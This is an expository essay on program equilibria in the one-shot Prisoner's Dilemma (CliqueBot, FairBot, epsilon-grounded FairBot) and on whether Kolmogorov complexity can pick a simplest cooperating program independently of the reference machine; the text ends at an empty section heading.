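# Is there a simplest cooperating program? Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of reference machine

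## Programs that read each other's source code, and why a simplest one is wanted

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mainly because they allow cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary game theory predicts that both players defect. Many programs achieve this, but if the players choose different ones, the two programs may fail to cooperate with each other. The players could avoid this by both choosing the simplest. Algorithmic information theory has a standard measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. But that length depends on the programming language, so it is an open question whether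 "the simplest cooperating program" means anything without specifying a language.

### The game and its equilibria

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives the other player 3. A player's expected payoff is therefore three times the probability that the other cooperates, minus the probability that the player cooperates. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so players who choose their actions directly both defect and get 0, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

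The usual formal treatment of the program version is Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). It starts from John von Neumann's point that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare with other files. Suppose the players submit programs p and q. The computer runs p on the text of q and q on the text of p, and the two resulting actions determine the payoffs. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning that neither player could earn strictly more by submitting a different program while the opponent's stays fixed.

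Authors differ on how to handle programs that never halt. Tennenholtz uses a small language without loops, in which every program halts. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, admit only sets of programs in which each one halts when given any other as input. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, allows a default action, such as defection, to replace the missing output of a program that runs forever. These choices have little effect on whether cooperation is possible, but they determine which programs are candidates for the simplest.

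Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in the new game. Two copies of DefectBot, the program that ignores its input and outputs D, form a program equilibrium because no program earns more than 0 against DefectBot. Other program equilibria rely on conditional cooperators, which cooperate with some opponents, including themselves, and defect against others, including DefectBot. The discussion below relies mostly on three of these programs.

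### CliqueBot: compare the texts

In the pseudocode, `opp` is the opponent's source text, `me` is the program's own source text, and `opp(me)` is the action the opponent's program outputs when it receives `me`.

```
CliqueBot(opp):
    if opp == me: return C
    else: return D
```

When both players submit this text, each copy finds that the two files match and cooperates, so both players get 2. If one player submits anything else, the files no longer match and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The deviating player can then earn at most 0, so deviating lowers that player's payoff by at least 2.

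The definition contains the word `me`, so the program needs access to its own source. The environment can simply supply it. Oesterheld assumes this, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write their programs in Python, each with a copy of its source attached. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have to obtain its own source, because the computer holds both files under the names P1 and P2 and the program only has to test whether P1 = P2.

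A program can also manage without any such help, by a trick that programmers call quining. Write the program with a blank in it, and call that text, blank included, T. Then fill the blank with a quotation of T. When the program runs, it takes the quoted T and fills T's blank with a quotation of T, and the result is the program's full source, character for character. The following line of Python does this, and leaves an exact copy of itself in the variable `me`:

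```
t='t=%r; me=t%%t'; me=t%t
```

The line can include further instructions, as long as the quotation includes them too. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this construction is available in any general-purpose programming language, so a program can always use `me`, though doing so takes more characters in some languages than in others.

The idea behind CliqueBot has occurred to several people. By Oesterheld's account McAfee published it in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each arrived at it again later. The name comes from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, who chose it because the program cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. That clique is very small. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a single comment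 is enough to fall outside it:

```
CliqueBot'(opp):
    # cooperates with copies
    if opp == me: return C
    else: return D
```

When this program plays the original CliqueBot, CliqueBot compares the opponent's text with its own, finds an extra line, and defects. The second program defects too, because its `me` stands for a text that includes the comment, and the opponent's text lacks it. Both players get 0. A comment has no effect on the instructions a computer carries out, but here it changes the programs' behaviour because that behaviour depends on the text.

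An extra space has the same effect, and so does swapping the two branches. Caspar Oesterheld explained the second case in an interview with Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. If one designer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", the two programs defect against each other. The four authors who came up with CliqueBot independently had the same idea but wrote it in different words, so their programs would also have defected against each other.

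Barasz and colleagues find that CliqueBot is still brittle when given a list of acceptable texts. The designer has to know in advance what other people will write, and has to list only programs that will cooperate in return. An ordinary CliqueBot would not cooperate with the new program, because the list makes that program's text different from its own.

### FairBot: look for a proof

The second program ignores the opponent's wording and asks what the opponent will do.

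```
FairBot_k(opp):
    if some text of at most k characters
       is a proof that opp(me) = C: return C
    else: return D
```

"Proof" here means a derivation in a fixed formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can express statements about what programs output, and a computer can check whether a text is a valid proof. There are finitely many texts of at most k characters, so the search always ends. Without the limit k it might not end, so the original FairBot of Barasz and colleagues, which has no limit, is strictly speaking a logical formula rather than a program. Critch, Dennis and Russell call the bounded version DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

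For large k, FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself. This is surprising because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Neither program contains a step that breaks this circle, so it looks as though both searches must run out and both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, gave them five minutes to discuss it, and report that around 95 per cent predicted defection.

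The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A formal system like Peano arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs, including, for any statement P, the sentence "if P has a proof, then P is true". Löb showed that if the system proves this sentence for some P, then it also proves P itself.

Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Ignoring the limit k for now, if P has a proof, then P is true, because each copy searches for a proof of P and cooperates if it finds one. The system can prove this implication by working through the code. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves P, so both copies find a proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved it in an unpublished draft.

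The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless chain of programs proving things about programs by using a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians can construct by a method related to quining. Let Ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then P". Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Then the system can also prove that Ψ has a proof, and from those two results it can prove P. By the code, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if Ψ has a proof, then P. This conclusion is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has now proved Ψ, and P follows.

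FairBot_k stops searching after k characters, so the argument has to work for proofs within that limit. Critch showed that it does. Write P(k) for the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy. Roughly, if the system can prove for all k at once that a proof of P(k) within k characters would make P(k) true, then P(k) holds for every k above some threshold. A large k helps because the proof has to include the number k, which takes only about as many characters as k has digits, so the limit grows far faster than the proof. The theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold. Below it, neither program finds a proof and both defect.

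If the formal system proves only true statements, neither player gains by deviating. FairBot_k never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it would first have to prove the false statement that the program cooperates. The other player therefore cannot get the payoff of 3, and no other payoff in the table exceeds 2. This equilibrium is looser than CliqueBot's, because some deviations leave the payoff unchanged. For example, a program that always cooperates also gets 2 against FairBot_k, once k is large enough for the very short proof that it cooperates. Adding a comment to the opponent's source need not prevent cooperation either, because it doesn't change whether the opponent cooperates, which is what FairBot_k tries to prove.

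The Löb argument does not use the payoffs. Critch, Dennis and Russell apply the same lemma to CupodBot_k, which is FairBot_k with C and D swapped. That program defects if it finds a proof that the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Although it cooperates by default, for large k it defects against its own copy. Two copies of a program of this kind both take the action that each tries to prove the other will take.

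### ε-grounded FairBot: run the opponent

The most obvious conditional cooperator runs the opponent's program and copies the result. Two such programs never finish, since each has to run the other, which has to run the first, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs this with one extra line, where ε is a small positive number:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(opp):
    with probability ε: return C
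    otherwise: return opp(me)
```

Suppose both players submit it. The first program usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, but at every level there is a chance ε that the program cooperates at once and ends the chain. The probability that the chain goes on for more than n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The chain always ends with a program that cooperates, and every level above copies that move, so both players cooperate every time. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move. In this program, the levels of simulation take the place of rounds.

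To see whether deviating pays, let the other player submit some program that cooperates with probability x when it receives the source of ε-grounded FairBot. The simulated opponent receives the same source as the real one, so it too cooperates with probability x. It follows that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. Using the formula from the payoff table, the deviating player expects

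3(ε + (1 − ε)x) − x = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

As long as ε is below 2/3, this rises with x and reaches its maximum of 2 at x = 1, so the best reply is to cooperate fully. At exactly 2/3 the other player is indifferent, and above that defecting is better. Oesterheld's note collecting these results gives the same bound for a table in which every payoff is 1 higher, since adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change how they compare.

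Unlike the other two programs, ε-grounded FairBot can lose a little. DefectBot earns 3ε against it, or 0.3 when ε is 0.1. ε-grounded FairBot is a conditional cooperator only in the sense that it defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. But it needs no proof system, only the ability to run the opponent's code.

### Too many equilibria

Programs can therefore cooperate, but in rather too many ways. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. It shows that, in the two-player case, program equilibria can produce any pair of payoffs that the players could reach by randomizing independently over their actions, provided each gets at least as much as the other could hold them down to. That minimum is 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so unequal bargains qualify. In the interview, Oesterheld gives an example in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per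 cent of the time. With the payoffs above, they get 0.8 and 2.4 respectively, and programs that compare texts can enforce this outcome by defecting against any other text.

Even if the designers put such bargains aside and both aim for 2 each, they still have to choose a program. FairBot_k has a version for every k, and ε-grounded FairBot has one for every ε. CliqueBot is the worst case. Adding a comment of ten lower-case letters produces 26¹⁰ variants, about 141 trillion, and each cooperates with itself and with none of the others. Every variant forms an equilibrium with its copy, so a designer cannot use the equilibrium conditions to choose among them. Two designers get 2 each if they choose the same variant and nothing otherwise.

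Designers who can talk to each other can agree on a program to submit. The problem Oesterheld describes to Filan arises when people write their programs separately, perhaps years apart. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, similarly imagine a slightly different CliqueBot coming from another community, so that the two CliqueBots fail to cooperate. A partial solution is to use programs that can cooperate with programs different from themselves. Oesterheld's note proves that the unbounded FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. But this helps only designers who have already avoided CliqueBot, and it doesn't tell them which program to write.

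Such designers need a rule that each can apply alone and that leads both to the same choice. "Pick the simplest" is a natural candidate, and people have proposed it. In an online discussion of programs that play small matrix games and can read each other's code, one contributor observed that there are many possible schemes for cooperating, each a different equilibrium, so a player needs some prior expectation about opponents to narrow the field. The contributor suggested that this would probably mean picking the simplest scheme, then randomizing over any remaining equilibria, but made the suggestion in passing and did not define "simplest".

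Choosing the simplest program is appealing because, if simple means short, it rules out the 141 trillion commented CliqueBots, which are all longer than the version without a comment. It also rules out versions with stray spaces. Leaving out the comment is an option that stands out to every designer, while no designer has a private reason to prefer one ten-letter comment to another.

The rule has to do more than thin the field, though. It has to pick out one program, and each designer has to be able to identify that program without consulting the other. For CliqueBot this means the same text to the last character, and length alone may not achieve it. Take Oesterheld's two versions with the branches swapped. In Python they come to

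```
return C if opp==me else D
return D if opp!=me else C
```

and the two lines have exactly the same number of characters. If these were the shortest candidates and each designer tossed a coin between them, the programs would match half the time and each player would expect 1 instead of 2. A further rule, say alphabetical order, would break the tie, but then both designers would have to hit on that further rule as well. They would also have to agree on what the program is supposed to be the simplest of. DefectBot is shorter than either line, and nobody set out to find DefectBot.

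Which program is shortest also depends on the programming language. Tennenholtz has the players write in an agreed language, so "shortest" has a definite meaning, since everyone can count characters in that language. Designers who have never agreed on a language lack this common measure. One may find the shortest CliqueBot in Python and the other the shortest in C++. Their programs will then defect against each other, as Critch notes of any two text-comparing programs written in those two languages. "Pick the simplest" would help these designers only if the same program came first whichever language they used.

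## The invariance theorem and the order it leaves open

The usual answer to worries about the choice of language is the invariance theorem of algorithmic information theory. It limits how much an object's complexity can change when the language changes, and the limit is the same for every object. Designers of cooperating programs can accept such changes as long as the candidates stay in the same order of complexity, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for short programs.

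### Kolmogorov complexity

The theory works with finite strings of zeros and ones. A machine U takes one string, the program p, and either halts with another string U(p) as its output or runs forever. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, treat such a machine as a programming language and its interpreter in one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on U is the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

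K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the number of bits in p.

In a program game, x can be the text of a cooperator and U the machine on which a designer measures its complexity. U can differ from the language of the game. The players may all have to submit Python, for example, while one of them measures complexity in Python and another in C++. K_U(x) can be much smaller than the length of x, as when x is a million copies of the letter "a", which a short loop can print. In any ordinary language, though, K_U(x) can't exceed the length of x by much, since a program can contain the text and print it.

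Programs tend to take fewer characters in languages with larger alphabets, so a fair comparison must measure length in bits. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff multiply the number of characters by the base-2 logarithm of the number of symbols in the alphabet. With 256 symbols, each character counts as 8 bits, so the 26-character CliqueBot `return C if opp==me else D` is 208 bits long.

The measure has two versions. Plain complexity allows any set of strings as programs. Prefix complexity, which Levin introduced and Chaitin later found independently, doesn't allow one program to be the beginning of another. Chaitin (1975), in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, compares programs to code words that arrive over a channel, and under this rule the receiver can tell where each one ends. Their values differ somewhat, but the invariance theorem and the constructions below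 apply to both versions.

### The theorem and its proof

A machine U is universal if, for each machine V, there is a fixed string v that makes U imitate V when placed before V's programs. That is, U(vp) = V(p) for every program p, and U runs forever on vp whenever V runs forever on p. Solomonoff introduced this condition and described v as the "translation instructions" from one machine to the other.

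Universal machines exist because a computer can list the descriptions of all machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and can run any machine from its description. Let U count the zeros at the start of its input until it reaches the first 1. If it has counted e zeros, it runs the machine Mₑ on whatever follows:

U(0ᵉ1p) = Mₑ(p).

The invariance theorem states that if U is universal, then for every machine V there is a constant c such that

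K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

To prove it, let v be the shortest string that makes U imitate V, and let p be a shortest program for x on V. Then U(vp) = V(p) = x, so vp is a program for x on U. Its length is |v| + K_V(x), and the shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that. The constant c is therefore |v|, which depends on the two machines but not on x.

The length |v| is the emulation cost of V on U. In programming terms, v is an interpreter for V's language that runs on U. If a short C++ program prints some text, a Python program can print it too by running a C++ interpreter on that program, and the same interpreter works for every text. When both machines are universal, the argument works in both directions, so the two complexities of any string differ by at most the larger of the two emulation costs.

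The proof does not guarantee a small constant. With the machine U above, the constant for emulating machine number 1,000,000 can be as high as 1,000,001 bits, because U reads the number as a row of zeros. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff show how to lower it. If U instead reads the number's 20 binary digits, with an extra 0 before each digit and a 1 to mark the end, the constant falls to 41 bits. If U reads only the number of digits in this padded form, followed by the digits themselves, it falls to 31. The theorem holds for all three versions of U, and in each case the constant also depends on where the emulated machine happens to be in the list.

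Kolmogorov's condition was weaker than Solomonoff's. He called U optimal if the inequality holds for every V, whether or not this is done by putting a fixed string in front of V's programs. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, describe a machine that is optimal but not universal. It accepts only programs of even length, and any ordinary program can be given an even length by putting 1 or 01 in front of it.

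They also prove that the difference does not affect plain complexity, because for every optimal machine there is a universal one on which every string has exactly the same complexity. The proof relies on the fact that a program starting with a very long run of zeros is never the shortest for its output, since a shorter program can encode the length of the run as a number. If the run is long enough, one can therefore reassign all the programs that start with it to a universal machine without changing any complexity.

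Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found the theorem independently. Solomonoff published it in 1964, with an informal proof, in work on inductive inference, and Kolmogorov published it in 1965. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff credit Chaitin with a version in 1966, but Bauwens and colleagues find that Chaitin's first paper doesn't consider optimality and that the result appears only in his second, from 1969.

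### How large the constant is

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a reference machine without being arbitrary. But he expected the complexities on different "reasonable" machines to differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. A few hundred bits correspond to a few dozen characters. That difference is negligible for a long novel, but it can be as large as the whole text of the one-line CliqueBot, which is 208 bits.

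Levin wanted a smaller constant because complexity often appears in an exponent. Bauwens and colleagues illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair. Someone tosses it 1,000 times and gets tails every time. A fair coin produces every sequence of that length with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but this one is suspicious because it is simple, and the strength of the evidence depends on 2 to the power of its complexity. Adding 30 bits to the complexity weakens the evidence by a factor of about a billion. Levin constructed a specific machine and thought the constant between it and other natural choices would probably be at most a few hundred bits, and perhaps only several tens in one version. He would have preferred a few bits, but thought this would require a very explicit idea of what counts as natural. Bauwens and colleagues believe nobody has used Levin's machine since.

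Others have written actual programs and counted the bits. Chaitin defined a universal machine in a version of LISP. John Tromp first used combinatory logic, a notation that builds every program out of a few basic operations, and obtained a universal machine of 425 bits. He later turned to the lambda calculus, Alonzo Church's notation in which programs consist entirely of functions applied to one another. His *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a universal machine of 232 bits. In 2026 he posted a smaller program, a 170-bit interpreter for the binary lambda calculus written in that same language, in a comment on the Hacker News thread *7 lines of code, 3 minutes*.

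Tromp specifies a machine, so he can replace the unspecified constants in theorems with numbers. On his machine, the plain complexity of a string is at most its length plus 4, because the program that copies its input takes 4 bits. Another standard theorem bounds the prefix complexity of a pair of strings by the complexity of the first, plus the complexity of the second given a shortest program for the first, plus a constant. Tromp's constant was 1,876 in combinatory logic and is 657 in the lambda calculus. Part of that improvement may come from tighter programming, so these constants reflect the programmer's skill as well as the language.

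These numbers describe how compact a language is, but the invariance theorem relies on an interpreter for one language written in another. Tromp provides one for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight one-character commands. It takes 829 bits in a version of his language that reads input in bytes, so moving from Brainfuck to Tromp's language raises complexities by roughly 829 bits at most. He leaves the reverse interpreter as an exercise for the reader, so this pair of languages has an explicit bound in only one direction.

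For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues estimate a constant of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. They base this on 8-bit home computers, on which an interpreter or compiler for a language such as Pascal sometimes fitted into several kilobytes, and they call the comparison a rough analogy. Kolmogorov's "hundreds of bits" therefore looks plausible for languages designed to be tiny, but the constant between commonly used languages seems to lie in the range he hoped to avoid. A constant of 100,000 bits is 12,500 characters, which is only a few pages of *War and Peace* but about 480 times the length of the one-line CliqueBot.

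### Statements that survive a bounded change

Most theorems about Kolmogorov complexity don't depend on the constant. Bauwens and colleagues call a statement O(1)-robust if it stays true whenever the complexities change by a bounded amount. For example, the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the sum of their separate complexities, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of their length. Changing the machine changes each side by at most a constant, which the logarithmic term absorbs.

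Other statements are not robust themselves but follow from stronger ones that are. For example, no algorithm can compute K_U(x) for every x, and the proof also rules out any algorithm that always comes within a fixed distance of K_U(x). This result holds on every universal machine, so even if the designers agreed on a machine, they would have no general procedure for finding the complexity of a text. They could search for shorter programs that print it, but each program they found would give only an upper bound.

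A statement can also be true on every machine without being robust. For every n, some string of n bits has complexity at least n, because there are 2ⁿ such strings and only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits. Subtracting a large enough constant from every complexity would make this false, but no machine has complexities that low.

Finally, some statements are true on one universal machine and false on another. Bauwens and colleagues mention that on some universal machines every complexity is even, while on others every complexity is odd. For example, their machine that accepts only programs of even length has only even complexities, and by their theorem some universal machine has the same complexities. Whether the complexity of CliqueBot is even therefore depends on the choice of machine.

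Bauwens and colleagues observe that "x is simpler than y" would have an objective, if somewhat arbitrary, meaning once everyone agreed on a language. "CliqueBot is simpler than FairBot" is a statement of this kind. Without an agreed language, comparisons can still be robust when they concern strings that grow without limit. A string of n zeros has a complexity of at most about log n, while most strings of n coin tosses have a complexity close to n. The zeros are therefore simpler than most strings of tosses on every universal machine once n is large enough, although how large depends on the machine. This argument doesn't apply to CliqueBot and FairBot, because they are two fixed programs and don't grow with n.

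### From values to order

The theorem does settle the order of two fixed programs if their complexities are far enough apart. Suppose that complexities on V exceed those on U by at most a, and complexities on U exceed those on V by at most b. The two emulation costs can serve as a and b. Let x be simpler than y on U by a gap of g bits, so that K_U(y) = K_U(x) + g. Then

K_V(y) ≥ K_U(y) − b = K_U(x) + g − b ≥ K_V(x) + g − (a + b).

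If g is greater than a + b, x is also simpler than y on V. If g equals a + b, the two may tie on V, and if g is smaller, the order may reverse.

This condition is hard for short programs to meet. At the lower end of the estimate for ordinary languages, 10,000 bits in each direction, one program would have to be more than 20,000 bits (2,500 characters) more complex than the other. The difference can't be larger than the complexity of the more complex program, so two programs that are both below 20,000 bits never meet the condition.

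Very small languages reduce the required gap, but not by enough for a program like CliqueBot. If Tromp's exercise also had a solution of 829 bits, the gap would be 1,658 bits, or about 207 characters, which is eight times the length of the one-line CliqueBot.

Two real languages may well put most short programs in the same order, since the numbers a and b allow for the worst case among all strings. But the invariance theorem gives no reason to expect this, so one has to measure particular programs in particular languages.

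### Any order on any list

For any finite list of texts and any order of them, there is a universal machine that puts them in that order. Take four conditional cooperators, written out in full in the language of the game with some fixed k and ε. Let CliqueBot′ be the version of CliqueBot with the added comment, and let U be any universal machine. Define a new machine V as follows:

```
V(0)     = the text of FairBot_k
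V(10)    = the text of CliqueBot′
V(110)   = the text of ε-grounded FairBot
V(1110)  = the text of CliqueBot
V(1111p) = U(p), for every string p
```

On any other input V runs forever. The last line makes V universal, because if U imitates some machine after the string w, then V imitates that machine after 1111w. V can therefore do everything U can, with programs 4 bits longer.

FairBot_k has complexity 1 on V, because V outputs FairBot_k's text on the input 0 and nothing on the empty string. CliqueBot′ has complexity 2, because the only shorter program that halts is 0, which outputs a different text. By the same reasoning, ε-grounded FairBot has complexity 3 and CliqueBot has complexity 4. Every other string is exactly 4 bits more complex on V than on U.

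FairBot_k is therefore the simplest of the four on V, although its text has to include a complete proof checker. CliqueBot′ is simpler than CliqueBot, even though it contains an extra comment. The four texts have 24 possible orders, and exchanging the codes produces a universal machine for each. For a list of n texts, the codes are 0, 10, 110 and so on, up to n − 1 ones followed by a 0. An input of n ones followed by p runs p on U, so the new machine can imitate U with n extra bits. The construction only requires the texts to be different.

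A small change can make the gaps arbitrarily large. Suppose W outputs a particular text x when its input is 0, and runs a program p on U only when p is preceded by m ones. Let m be 1,000, and suppose x has complexity 300 on U and another text y has complexity 250. On W, x has complexity 1 and y has complexity 1,250. A designer who measured only on W would find x simpler by 1,249 bits, even though y is simpler on U.

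This is consistent with the gap condition. Complexities on W exceed those on U by at most 1,000, and complexities on U exceed those on W by at most 299, so the gap on W would have to be greater than 1,299 to guarantee the same order on U. If y had complexity 301 on U, the gap on W would be 1,300, and x would be simpler on both machines. The example also shows that no threshold below a + b would be safe in general. However large the gap on one machine is, we can't infer the order on another without knowing how long a program each machine needs to emulate the other.

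### The cost of imitating a contrived machine

Although V needs only a short string to imitate U, U needs a long one to imitate V. Let v be a string that makes U imitate V. U must output the text of FairBot_k when it receives v followed by 0, so v can be at most 1 bit shorter than the shortest program for that text on U. The same reasoning applies to the other three texts. U has no short codes for these texts, so v has to contain enough information to produce all four.

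Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives an extreme example of this asymmetry, with a list of one text. The text is a string s of a million random coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on a natural machine. A second machine outputs s when its input is 0, and runs p on the natural machine when its input is 1p. The second machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the natural one, but the natural one needs about a million bits to imitate the second, because it must be given s. Müller tries to use this difference to rule out contrived machines.

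For short cooperators the difference is much harder to see. To favour the one-line CliqueBot, a machine needs only a code for a text of 208 bits. Another machine could imitate it by storing that text and a few instructions for recognising the code. If those instructions are short, the total is a few hundred bits, about the constant that Kolmogorov expected between any two reasonable machines. The length of the emulator therefore may not show that a machine favours a particular CliqueBot, though it would show that a machine favours a million random bits.

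Libraries also give ordinary languages short codes for longer texts. If a language's standard library included a function that returned the source of FairBot_k, a short program could print that source by calling the function, however long the proof checker was. The library's maintainers might have added the function because people often needed it, without meaning to affect anyone's choice of a simplest program. A designer who measured complexity in that language could still rank FairBot_k first, while one whose language lacked the function ranked CliqueBot first. Both would be using universal machines, and the invariance theorem would hold between them.

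## What the simplest conditional cooperator would be the simplest of

Designers who want the simplest cooperator have to decide what to compare before they choose a language to compare it in. They might want the program text with the shortest description, the simplest pattern of responses to opponents regardless of the text that produces it, or the shortest program that has every property on a list they choose. These aims can lead to different programs even within a single language.

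### Text and behaviour

Kolmogorov complexity is a measure of texts. The examples below count characters instead because that is easier, although a long, repetitive comment adds many characters but only a little complexity.

A program's behaviour is the action it takes against each possible opponent. Programs with different source code can have the same behaviour. For example, adding a comment to CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, doesn't change its behaviour. A designer might therefore ignore differences in source code and look for the simplest behaviour.

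But opponents read the source code, so two programs with the same behaviour can earn different payoffs. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates under the same condition, so the two programs take the same action against every opponent. Their texts differ because JustBot contains a copy of FairBot's source where FairBot refers to itself. Suppose an opponent cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against every other text. FairBot and this opponent cooperate, and each gets 2. JustBot also cooperates, since it can prove that the opponent would cooperate with FairBot, but the opponent sees a different text and defects, so JustBot gets −1.

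The difference disappears if no opponent's action depends on how a program is worded. Barasz and colleagues define a class of "modal agents", which base their actions only on what they can prove about how the opponent acts. They show that a modal agent treats two programs the same if they provably behave alike, so no modal agent can exploit JustBot. JustBot's safety therefore depends on which opponents the game allows.

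Whether a program cooperates with itself depends on its text as well as its behaviour. CliqueBot cooperates only with one particular text, its own. A second program with different text could behave identically, cooperating only with CliqueBot's text, and it would defect against its own copy. The shortest program that behaves like a given CliqueBot may therefore not cooperate with itself.

### How the list of properties decides the answer

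Suppose the designers write one-line Python functions and count characters. As before, `opp(x)` is the action the opponent takes when it receives the text x. The table adds one program to those already introduced: TitForTatBot, which Duclaux and colleagues include in their library. It runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. The four lines of code are

```
CooperateBot:         return C
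TitForTatBot:         return opp("return C")
CliqueBot:            return C if opp==me else D
ε-grounded FairBot:   return C if random()<.1 else opp(me)
```

A program is exploited if it cooperates while its opponent defects. The last column is about a comment in the opponent's source that doesn't change how the opponent plays.

| Program | Characters | Cooperates with itself | Defects against DefectBot | Never exploited | Ignores the comment |
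|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 8 | yes | no | no | yes |
| TitForTatBot | 22 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CliqueBot | 26 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 36 | yes | with probability 1 − ε | no | yes |
| FairBot_k | includes a proof checker | for large k | yes | yes | if the proof still fits |

If the designers ask only for a program that cooperates with itself, CooperateBot is the shortest in the table. But DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot, so they will also want the program to defect against DefectBot. A program with both properties is a conditional cooperator, and the shortest one in the table is TitForTatBot, four characters shorter than CliqueBot.

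TitForTatBot is still a poor choice. A program that cooperates only with the text `return C` gets a payoff of 3 against it, so two copies of TitForTatBot are not in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of a game restricted to eight programs, including TitForTatBot and FairBot_k but not CliqueBot. In every equilibrium where both players are certain to cooperate, each chooses FairBot_k with probability at least 1/9 and TitForTatBot with probability at most 2/3, so TitForTatBot can't sustain cooperation alone.

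Requiring that the program is never exploited rules out TitForTatBot and ε-grounded FairBot, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Of the programs in the table, CliqueBot is then the shortest one left. Requiring that the program also ignore irrelevant comments rules out CliqueBot and leaves only FairBot_k, which is by far the longest of the five in Python.

FairBot_k only partly meets the last requirement. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and the statement has to name the opponent. Only finitely many statements have at most k symbols, so FairBot_k cooperates with only finitely many opponents. A programmer can therefore pad CooperateBot with useless instructions until FairBot_k defects against it.

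Barasz and colleagues object that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot when it could defect and earn 3. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. It searches for the second proof in a stronger formal system. They also prove that some condition like the second is necessary, because any modal agent that considers only how the opponent acts towards the agent itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. Designers who share this objection would have to accept a longer program than FairBot.

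### The language of the game

The computer has to run whatever the players submit, so the game needs a programming language. A designer can measure program length in a different language, but the game's own is an obvious candidate because every player has to know it. If all designers used it, they could ignore the extra length of an emulator between it and other languages.

The result still reflects what the game's language happens to provide. Duclaux and colleagues define a small language in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs. Proof search is one of its basic operations, and it has built-in names for the two players. FairBot_k and CliqueBot could be written there as follows, where `eq` means that two programs are literally the same:

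```
FairBot_k:  search k (plays opp self C) (const C) (const D)
CliqueBot:  search k (eq opp self)      (const C) (const D)
```

In one language, FairBot_k takes one more symbol than CliqueBot, while in plain Python it needs a proof checker. Both measurements are correct for programs in their own language, but a designer who wants one answer for games in both languages can't get it by measuring in the language of each game.

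Some games allow more than one programming language. Critch and colleagues point out that the players' programs could be in different languages, since Peano arithmetic can describe what any program does. Each file could carry a label specifying its interpreter. If one designer submits a Python program and the other a C++ program, the rules provide no way to convert length in one language into length in the other. The game therefore doesn't determine which language to use for measuring simplicity.

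It also doesn't help designers who choose a program before they know which game it will enter. They could measure complexity in their own language and translate the simplest program later, but two translators may produce different texts, and two CliqueBots with different texts defect against each other. FairBot tolerates differences in text much better. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different languages still cooperate, even when they search for proofs in formal systems that contradict each other, as long as both systems contain a suitable common core.

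### Choosing k and ε

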